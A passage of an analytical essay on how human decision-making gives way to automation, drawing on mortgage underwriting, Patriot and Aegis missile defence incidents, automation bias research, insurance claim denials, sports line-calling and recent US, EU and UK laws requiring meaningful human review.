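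The human share did not keep falling as the simple model predicts. Lenders used the two systems for about two-thirds of American mortgages in 2023, not much more than in 2001. Some large lenders have their own systems, so people don't handle all of the remaining third, but difficult applications still reach them. Fewer people may be able to handle those applications, though. According to National Mortgage News' *Improving underwriting will mean making inclusive automated models*, many younger underwriters have only ever worked with automation.

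As in the stock market, better individual decisions did not guarantee a safer system. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that when early users of Loan Prospector had an extra 4.4 percentage points of the market in a postcode area, house prices there rose by an additional 1.8% by 1996 and 3.9% by 2000, because people could borrow more. Prices in different places also began to move together more closely, because lenders across the country applied the same rules and changed them on the same day. An earlier study by Foote, Loewenstein and Willen found no effect on house prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan attribute the difference to their own use of data on individual lenders, which seems better suited to the question.

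After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that a borrower could repay. Like the trading halts, the law restricts the results that the industry may produce but does not require a human to decide each case.

### Insurance

Insurers divide the work similarly. Formulas price most ordinary car and home policies, and many life insurers now approve younger, healthy applicants from databases and questionnaires without a medical examination. Human underwriters handle applicants who have complicated histories or want very large sums. They also insure things too unusual for a formula, such as a satellite or an oil platform, and help set the limits within which the formulas operate.

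Human underwriters may not always keep deciding on large and unusual risks. They do so now partly because a formula needs many similar past cases, and there are not many satellites. A language model that can read an engineer's report depends less on past cases. Insurers can also afford a careful human check on a large risk, because a single mistake can cost more than an underwriter's salary for many years. But this justifies the check only while it improves the decision.

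### Whether these cases show that a rule can fail

One objection is that nobody had tried to reserve these decisions for humans. Mortgage lenders were always free to use a formula, so the decline of the human underwriter shows that competition exerts pressure, but not that competition would have overcome a law. Firms also replaced hand weavers and lift operators, and that doesn't tell us whether a constitution can keep judges human.

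The objection is correct for mortgages but only partly correct for the trading floor, where two rules did stand in the way. The exchange's auction procedure required a specialist to handle each trade, and the exchange weakened it step by step as customers asked for speed. A body that competes for business is badly placed to keep a rule that drives customers away. The federal rule protecting manual quotes was stronger, since it bound the NYSE's rivals too. While it was in force, the NYSE kept nearly four-fifths of the trading in its listed stocks, even as the floor's share of the exchange's own volume fell. After the SEC ended the protection, the exchange lost most of that business in less than five years. The people who wanted the rule repealed were the ones who used the market. However, the SEC had not adopted the rule to preserve human judgment, and few people outside the industry cared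 whether specialists survived. A rule that kept judges or doctors in charge would have more defenders.

A law can also slow competition without stopping it. Suppose a law requiring human loan officers cannot stop business from moving to lenders abroad but cuts *s* from 20% to 2%. The human share then takes about 27 years to fall from 90% to 50%, instead of two and a half. Whether that is a success depends on what the legislature wanted the time for, and on whether the officers are still making the decisions at the end of it.

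## When there is no time for a human to decide: air and missile defence

A warship's crew may have less than a minute between a missile appearing on radar and hitting the ship. A rule that a human must approve the shot to stop it can fail because people are too slow, even if their judgment is good. By contrast, a bank that keeps its loan officers loses customers over years, so its managers have time to reconsider.

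### How many seconds are left

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the sea, where the curve of the Earth hides them for most of their flight. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, so a radar sees a little past the visible horizon. The distance in kilometres at which it can first see a target is roughly

*D* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ is the height of the radar and *h*₂ the height of the target, both in metres. A radar 20 m above the water can see a missile flying at 5 m from about 27.6 km. At 680 m/s, twice the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 40 seconds.

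The crew can't spend all 40 seconds deciding. The radar needs several looks to confirm that the object is real and to work out its course, and the interceptor needs time to leave the launcher and reach the missile. The time left for a person is

*T* = (*D* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*u* − *s*

Here *d* is the distance from the ship at which the interceptor should meet the missile, *v* is the missile's speed, *u* is the interceptor's average speed, and *s* is the time needed for detection, tracking and launch. The table uses illustrative values of 800 m/s for *u* and 10 seconds for *s*.

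| Speed of the missile | Seconds left if the interceptor must meet it 8 km out | Seconds left if 3 km is far enough |
|---|---|---|
| 270 m/s | 53 | 77 |
| 680 m/s | 9 | 22 |
| 1,000 m/s | none | 11 |

A captain who accepts an interception at 3 km gains some time to think, but if the interceptor misses, there is no time to fire another. If four missiles arrive together at 680 m/s and one officer must approve each shot, the officer has about two seconds to decide on each instead of nine.

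How much time a crew has depends partly on its equipment. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could in principle see the same missile from 235 km, almost six minutes before impact. A navy that wanted to keep humans in the loop could gain time by buying aircraft, but it could not keep one above every ship. Against slower missiles, the table suggests that a practised crew has long enough to approve each shot.

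### Who fires in each mode

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, operates in either semi-automatic mode, with an operator in the loop, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can still abort the missile in flight (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years.

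Aegis, the combat system on many American cruisers and destroyers, has a wider range of settings. In most of them, a person must act before the ship fires a missile. In the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that meets conditions the captain approved beforehand, such as a certain speed, height and direction, unless the crew blocks it.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many ships carry as a last resort, and it can search, track and fire by itself. It is effective to about 1.5 km, a distance that a missile flying at 680 m/s covers in just over two seconds. A crew that wants to use it against such a missile has to switch it to automatic in advance.

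Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Public accounts usually describe a human operator who approves the launch of an interceptor. But the operator cannot make a second forecast of the landing point in the time available, so the approval rests almost entirely on the computer's forecast.

### How Patriot's crews came to rely on automatic mode

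Patriot's designers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s against Soviet nuclear missiles. Once someone gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify. In automatic mode, Patriot's operators also could do little to influence its choices except stop it.

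Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations poorly. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use that mode. This in effect reserved every decision to fire for humans.

Patriot crews switched from semi-automatic to automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Semi-automatic mode could not deal with Scuds because the engagement was too fast and complicated for a person to take part in directly. Experts have argued ever since about how many Scuds Patriot destroyed. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that crews came close to shooting down friendly aircraft, but none did, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the system.

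Using automatic mode against ballistic missiles was sensible, and Hawley thinks a heavy missile attack requires it. But the Army's general reliance on it worried him. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the consequences, which he says had no effect. The Army later reduced both the experience of its crews and their training.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified the objects it detected. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. Instead, Patriot's culture encouraged crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system "without question".

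### Two friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles hurt anyone or damaged coalition property.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which Patriot classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot units had no general air-defence role in that war, but they could defend themselves against such missiles. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide, close to the nine seconds in the example above. They fired, and both airmen in the Tornado died.

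Units then began to put their launchers on standby. Patriot could remain in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders another chance to check the target. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot was killed.

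A human was in the loop when Patriot shot down the F-18, but nobody decided to fire. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board adds that such mistakes were likely because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the main fighting, and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Even a system that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its targets would have been friendly. Of the eleven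 targets Patriot actually engaged, two were friendly, or 18%. The electronic system that was supposed to identify friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, which did not surprise the board because exercises had shown the same failure.

Patriot therefore only partly outperformed people in 2003. It did better than a person could have against ballistic missiles, which left almost no time to act, but it was no better at telling a missile from a jet. Its crews gave up both decisions together because one automatic mode covered both.

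### Taking the decision back

After the second incident, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar limits were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

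The Army also changed the equipment. Standby had been a poor way to prevent automatic firing, so engineers added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which Patriot can't fire until an operator explicitly consents. The Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, calls this a step back from full automation. The change counts against the idea that decisions delegated to machines never return to humans. A military did return a decision to humans after seeing the harm automation had done to its own side, and the Air Force's order did so within weeks. The military has not had to find out how much that order would have weakened its defences under a heavy missile attack.

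Training was harder to change. The Army added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not make the training substantially longer. Its personnel system also did not keep operators in the job long enough to become expert. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, crews still made the kind of mistakes that had killed the three airmen.

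### A warm body at the console

Hawley wrote in 2017 that for roughly twenty years American law had required "positive human control" over systems such as Patriot. Nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and he thought the requirement had made little difference. Officials, he wrote, were satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Hawley has a personal stake in this account because the Army ignored his warning, and most of the detailed public evidence about Patriot's crews comes from him. He also does not report how often crews stopped an engagement that the software had begun, which would be the best test of his remark. But others reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control.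 According to Hawley, the Army's own board said the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. That remark also fits the standard that a reservation survives only if the human's judgment still changes outcomes. On that view, the reservation could fail just because the Army shortened a course, even if Patriot's software and the law stayed the same.

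Better training would help, but Hawley doubts it could solve the problem. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone watching a machine that is nearly always right. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's inquiry, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Software that made fewer mistakes would kill fewer friendly pilots, but it would also make the job more boring and give crews less practice at catching errors.

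### When people decided: the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. His crew told him it was descending towards the ship, but Aegis's records show it was climbing. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

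Humans were in the loop throughout, and they had far longer to decide than Patriot's crews had with the Tornado. The computer had the right altitude, but the crew, expecting an attack, misread or misreported it. The captain of a nearby American frigate, also following the aircraft, judged it not to be a threat. His doubts show one benefit of having people decide separately, but they did not reach the person giving the order in time.

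Patriot's software later made much the same error as the crew of the *Vincennes* when it misclassified a friendly jet as an attacker, so the *Vincennes* does not show that the machine should have decided. In both cases a few people had to interpret a confusing picture quickly while expecting an attack. Requiring human approval adds a useful check only if the person has the time and information to disagree. Researchers on human error discussed the *Vincennes* widely, but Hawley found no mention of it in two decades of Patriot's human-factors documents.

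### What American rules require

American policy does not reserve the decision to fire for a human. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), first issued in 2012, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without a human in the loop. The research service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

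What is "appropriate" depends on the situation, and the directive's rules are looser for defence than for attack. Most new autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. This requirement does not apply to weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. A senior official can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

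The exemption fits the time available, since it applies where nobody could approve each shot. But it depends on the weapon's intended target, and Patriot's intended targets in 2003 were missiles, yet it also shot down friendly aircraft.

The Pentagon can also revise the directive quickly, because it doesn't have to ask Congress. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The definition of an autonomous weapon now centres on whether a system can select and attack targets without further human intervention. CSIS wants it to cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. That would be an improvement for anyone who wants human judgment to count, because a drone's human operator may simply attack whatever the software assigns.

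Congress has considered putting the rule into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the directive's phrase about human judgment and adds "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

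These provisions are more useful than "positive human control", because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a stop button and keeps records. A register of near misses might also have helped Patriot's crews, who never learned what the tests had shown. But a weapon could have every feature on the list and still fire without approval. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons, and the testing office that would have to check these weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

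The House committee's less detailed version told the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues. The Arms Control Association thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would get through Congress. A later text of the act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones.

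AI suppliers have also become involved. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the AI company Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the dispute. Whatever the outcome, suppliers can see that they may lose government business if they disagree with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons.

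### Too many drones for too few people

According to CSIS, Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, or about 170 a day, and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in October 2025. A Shahed flies at roughly 50 m/s, so defenders who first see one 28 km away have about nine minutes before it reaches them, which is plenty of time for a person to approve a shot.

The difficulty with drones is their number. If 60 reach a city within 20 minutes and one officer must approve every shot, she has 20 seconds for each. Six officers could spend two minutes on each drone. An army can train more officers to handle many drones, but that wouldn't give anyone more time to decide about a fast missile. The case for letting machines fire at cheap, slow drones is therefore largely about cost, as it was for mortgage lenders, and a government could choose to pay for more officers.

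Speed still matters in some places, such as a trench that a small drone reaches seconds after anyone hears it. The Pentagon is also trying to speed up the approvals needed to buy and field weapons against drones, through a memo that *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November.

### From stopping missiles to attacking people

Time pressure is usually weaker in attack than in defence. An attacker can often choose when to strike, so an officer can spend ten minutes on a target if she needs to. Delegation would spread little beyond defence if reaction time were the only reason for it.

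Armies have reasons besides speed to make drones more autonomous. CSIS reports that a typical strike with a small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, somebody to watch the sensors, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, so armies have a strong motive to use fewer people per strike. Autonomy also helps against jamming. Most drones need a constant link to an operator, but a drone that can find its own target is still useful if the enemy cuts that link.

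A human can still choose the target when a drone is likely to be jammed, because an operator can pick it while the link works and let software steer the drone over the last stretch. CSIS says that navigation help and automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine. Keeping the choice with a human is harder when a drone must look for targets after it has lost contact. CSIS is inconsistent about how common this is. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and that the United States must start experimenting or fall behind. The earlier statement seems more careful than the later one, which helps CSIS's argument.

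There is some historical evidence both for and against autonomous firing spreading from defence to attack. Ships have carried Phalanx guns that can fire by themselves since about 1980, and for decades navies did not extend that permission to attacks on people. This is only limited reassurance, because until recently no software could identify a soldier reliably enough to be useful, so navies gave up little by holding back. Patriot's record is more worrying. Letting it fire by itself at ballistic missiles began as an exception and became a habit. Within twelve years that habit had contributed to the deaths of three airmen on the same side, although nobody had decided to let the system attack crewed aircraft.

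Institutions are now forming around autonomy in general, with no special focus on defence. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission includes building cheap unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange". CSIS says the group that might form its core started in late 2025 with $225 million and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. This mission does not require the command to remove humans from decisions to kill, but the command will have to justify the cost of each person it keeps involved.

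A rule that reserves decisions to attack people for humans could still let officers decide in advance, as Aegis captains do when they approve conditions for firing. How much judgment the officer exercises then depends on how long the permission lasts, how large an area it covers and how well the officer knows what is there. A captain who sets a gun to automatic for ten minutes in open water has a good idea of what it might hit, but even after a morning of deliberation, an officer who sends fifty drones to look for soldiers in a town over three hours does not have a good idea of what they might hit.

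## How a recommendation becomes the decision

Patriot crews handed decisions to a machine because incoming missiles left them no time to decide. A loan office isn't under that time pressure, and its managers may sincerely want the officers to keep deciding. The officers can still lose the decision through a ratchet, a series of steps towards machine decision-making, each easier to take than to reverse.

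The steps are hard to reverse because undoing them costs more than taking them. Suppose a bank buys a scoring system that costs €200,000 to introduce and will save €300,000 over five years. Conditions then change, and over the next five years the system will cost €100,000 more than human officers would. The bank still keeps it, because recruiting and training officers again would cost €1 million.

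### Six steps

At first the model only advises the officer, who sees its score beside the file and may ignore it. Advice is easy to introduce because nobody loses any authority, but it is harder to take away. If the bank switches the model off and a borrower defaults, somebody will ask why the bank stopped looking at the score.

Next, the software fills in the recommended answer by default, and the officer changes it only if she disagrees. This saves time and makes officers more consistent, which the research on clinical judgment suggests is a real gain. But officers no longer record what they would have decided without the model, so the bank loses the evidence it needs to tell whether their own judgment added anything.

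The bank then requires a written reason whenever someone overrides the model, but not when they agree with it. Auditors have good grounds for wanting one, since an unexplained override may reflect prejudice rather than insight. Dropping the requirement later would look like permission to decide arbitrarily, and requiring reasons for every decision would be expensive, so disagreeing with the model remains more work than agreeing.

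Once the software records overrides, a manager can easily count them. An officer who overrides 12% of recommendations when her colleagues average 3% will have to explain why. If the bank finds that overrides make results worse, as the bail study found for most judges, the manager has a good reason to discourage them. The average then falls, and the officers who still override stand out more.

The fifth step is to cut staff and time per case to what agreeing takes. Say that an officer needs 20 minutes to read a file properly and write up an override, but only 90 seconds to accept a recommendation, and that she overrides 2% of cases. Her average time per case is

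0.98 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 20 ≈ 1.9 minutes

A manager who plans staffing from that average is following normal practice. The officer would have enough time if she knew in advance which 2% of files needed 20 minutes, but she has to read them to find out. Giving her 20 minutes for every file would take about ten times as many staff. The bank would struggle to justify the expense, because officers who don't have time to read the files find few errors.

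Finally, the bank removes the human or, if the law requires one, has her sign off on decisions in bulk. By then she changes so few outcomes that removing her makes no visible difference, and the bank saves her salary. To have people make the decisions again, the bank would need staff it no longer employs.

An organisation can skip steps or stop at any of them. Nobody needs to plan the whole sequence, since each step has its own justification and a different manager may take each one.

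### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Even without pressure from managers, people tend to accept a machine's answer. One cause is automation bias. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students in a simple flight simulation watched gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that prompted them to act and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

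These were students with little at stake, but the researchers found similar errors among professional pilots. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, cited in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks to do at once. Cutting the time per case is therefore likely to make reviewers less critical.

Anchoring, the pull of a number on a person's later estimate, can affect even a reviewer who thinks the case through. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested it in 2006 on 52 German legal professionals, who read about a shoplifter and then rolled dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled 3 chose 5.3 months on average and those who rolled 9 chose 7.8,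 although they had rolled the dice themselves and so had every reason to know that the number was irrelevant.

A risk score is relevant, so a reviewer should give it some weight. But once she has seen it, she can't easily tell how much of her opinion is her own. The simplest remedy is to have her write down her judgment before she sees the score. The kidney specialists in the 2026 trial did this, and bad advice from the AI hardly ever misled them.

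### Half a per cent and 1.2 seconds

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked each person 24 questions and entered the answers, and software calculated the profile. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that obtained the official figures. The foundation attributed this partly to clerks' lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief that the computer was objective.

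Time per case is better evidence that clerks had stopped deciding than a low override rate, which does not prove it by itself. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

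Cigna's system compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay. It sent mismatches to a doctor, who could sign off a batch without opening the patients' files. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and this process complied in little more than name. Cigna called the reporting misleading and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures that patients had already received. The software was a simple matching program, and nobody had shown that it decided better than a doctor who read the file. A recommendation can therefore become the decision even when the software doesn't decide better than a person, as long as agreeing with it takes little effort.

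Doctors, by contrast, often override the computer when they prescribe drugs. Many hospital prescribing systems warn of allergies and dangerous combinations, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. The doctor's own order is the default, so she can dismiss a warning with a click or two, whereas heeding it means finding another drug. Like the Polish clerks who agreed with the computer, the doctors seem to have done what took less work. A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors judged carefully either, because those who see dozens of pointless warnings a day can dismiss the important one too.

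### Tennis and baseball

Professional tennis moved most of the way from human to machine line calls in about two decades. At first, line judges called balls in or out, and the chair umpire could overrule them. In March 2006, a tournament in Miami let players appeal to Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras, and the US Open did the same that summer. The officials' call still stood unless a player appealed, and players had only a few unsuccessful appeals per set, so Hawk-Eye settled only a handful of points in a match.

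The appeals also put human errors on a big screen in front of the crowd. Players lost most of their challenges, but every one they won was public evidence that a machine should have made the call. In 2020 organisers wanted fewer people on court because of the pandemic, so the US Open replaced line judges with electronic calling on all but its two main courts. The Australian Open did the same on every court the following year. The line judges did not come back after the pandemic. The men's tour made electronic calling standard in 2025, and Wimbledon, which had used line judges for 147 years, replaced about 300 of them the same year.

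At that tournament an operator accidentally switched off the system on part of Centre Court. A ball landed clearly out, the system made no call, and the umpire ordered the players to replay the point. The club then changed the system so that operators could no longer switch it off during a match. By this stage, the natural way to fix a failure was to remove another opportunity for human error. The French Open still used line judges in 2025, which was easier on clay because the ball leaves a mark that an umpire can inspect.

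Major League Baseball stopped at an earlier step. Since the 2026 season, cameras have tracked every pitch, but the umpire behind home plate still calls it a ball or a strike. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call, and the camera system then settles it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. In 2025 spring training trials, players won 52% of their challenges.

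The umpire decides before the machine's answer appears, so neither automation bias nor anchoring can affect the call. The umpire also remains responsible for most pitches, because teams have to use their challenges sparingly. This seems a sensible place to stop automating, but one season of baseball is weak evidence that the arrangement will last. Tennis kept the same arrangement for about 14 years before replacing it.

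### What the law counts as a human decision

A law that bans only "solely" automated decisions gives an organisation a reason to add a person, whether or not that person changes anything. Courts have begun to examine whether the person actually decides. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse somebody a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left unprotected, because the agency would not count as making a decision and the bank's decision would not count as automated.

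The ruling's test is what determines the outcome, so it is much harder to evade than a rule that only requires a human signature. It gives lenders and agencies some incentive to let officers depart from scores, since a score with less influence may fall outside Article 22. But it sets no threshold for how much influence is too much, and no minimum time an officer must spend on a file. An agency can also keep its method if one of Article 22's exceptions applies, and the borrower may then get human involvement only by asking for it.

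Dutch judges had already taken a similar approach to platform work. Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024) describes April 2023 rulings in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including fraud scores and the deactivation of drivers' accounts. In 2025, an Austrian court found that decisions based on the profiling of jobseekers were not solely automated. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) lists the measures that supported this finding: training advisers to assess people independently, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping, discussing the outcome with the person concerned, and independent review and moderation of decisions. To match these measures, the Polish employment offices would have needed more than a button for changing the profile. Whether advisers use the discretion they formally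 have is a separate question, which override rates and time records could help to answer.

Colorado has gone furthest in requiring organisations to prove that their human reviewers make the decisions. Its attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) explains that the rules presume a score or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the person deciding analysed substantial other information, and had the expertise, the authority and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. An employer therefore cannot rebut it if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

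The reference to time seems to be a late addition. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two proposed standards, and neither listed time as evidence. One listed a judgment the reviewer recorded before seeing the machine's output, which is the best protection against anchoring. Under the adopted rules, a decision that departs from the score also counts as evidence of independence. That partly reverses the fourth step of the ratchet by giving employers a reason to want some departures on record, though it might also encourage a few token ones.

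An employer that can't rebut the presumption may still use the software, but it must tell rejected applicants what role the software played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require it to describe any human reviewer's role. Applicants can then ask for a human to review the decision, and AI may not assist in that review.

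If an employer rejects 1,000 applicants and proper consideration takes 20 minutes each, rebutting the presumption for all of them takes about 333 hours. If the employer instead accepts that the law applies, software can send the 1,000 letters, and if 5% of applicants ask for an hour-long review, the reviews take 50 hours. The employer therefore saves time by letting the machine decide and providing a human only for those who complain, which is the weakest form of reservation. Those reviews could still be substantive. AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade association, told the state that its members would need qualified reviewers with training and access to the primary evidence, and that they had too little time to set this up.

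Enforcement is uncertain. Staney reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, that firms have 60 days to correct a violation, and that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for a narrower presumption and at least a year's delay. The statute, which the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026, also leaves a way around the rules because it excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or present information for human review, and a language model's summary can steer a reader without containing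 any score.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, limits how employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on such a system. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use an output that the human can't corroborate or finds misleading. Once somebody shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system.

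The reviewer may check the output against the same data that produced it. Suppose software reports that a warehouse worker was idle for two hours because her scanner recorded nothing. The reviewer opens the scanner log, finds a two-hour gap and signs. The reviewer has confirmed the calculation without learning that the scanner was broken. According to two California Legislature analyses, two earlier versions of the bill required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, and the older version required it even where the system only assisted the decision. Both requirements would have been harder to satisfy by rereading the same data.

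The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an investigation takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $120. Counting only the penalty, the employer comes out ahead by skipping investigations unless the state catches at least 24% of violations. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so a large employer risks more than the penalty. But SmarterArticles notes that workers can't sue under the act themselves. It also cites a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer said that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals at a Baltimore warehouse without input from supervisors. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system, which doesn't show how often they did.

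California's privacy regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027, define human involvement more strictly. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employer that cut review time to 90 seconds per case would struggle to meet the second condition honestly, though the test as he describes it includes no time requirement.

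*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called in September for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The committee wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*), and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. He cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight, which argued that such policies often expect people to do things that evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

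The committee's report is not binding. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the government made no commitments by its deadline for responding. British law has moved in the opposite direction. Shoosmiths points out that the old ban gave organisations a reason to include a person in the process, and that the 2025 reform removes this reason for most decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records.

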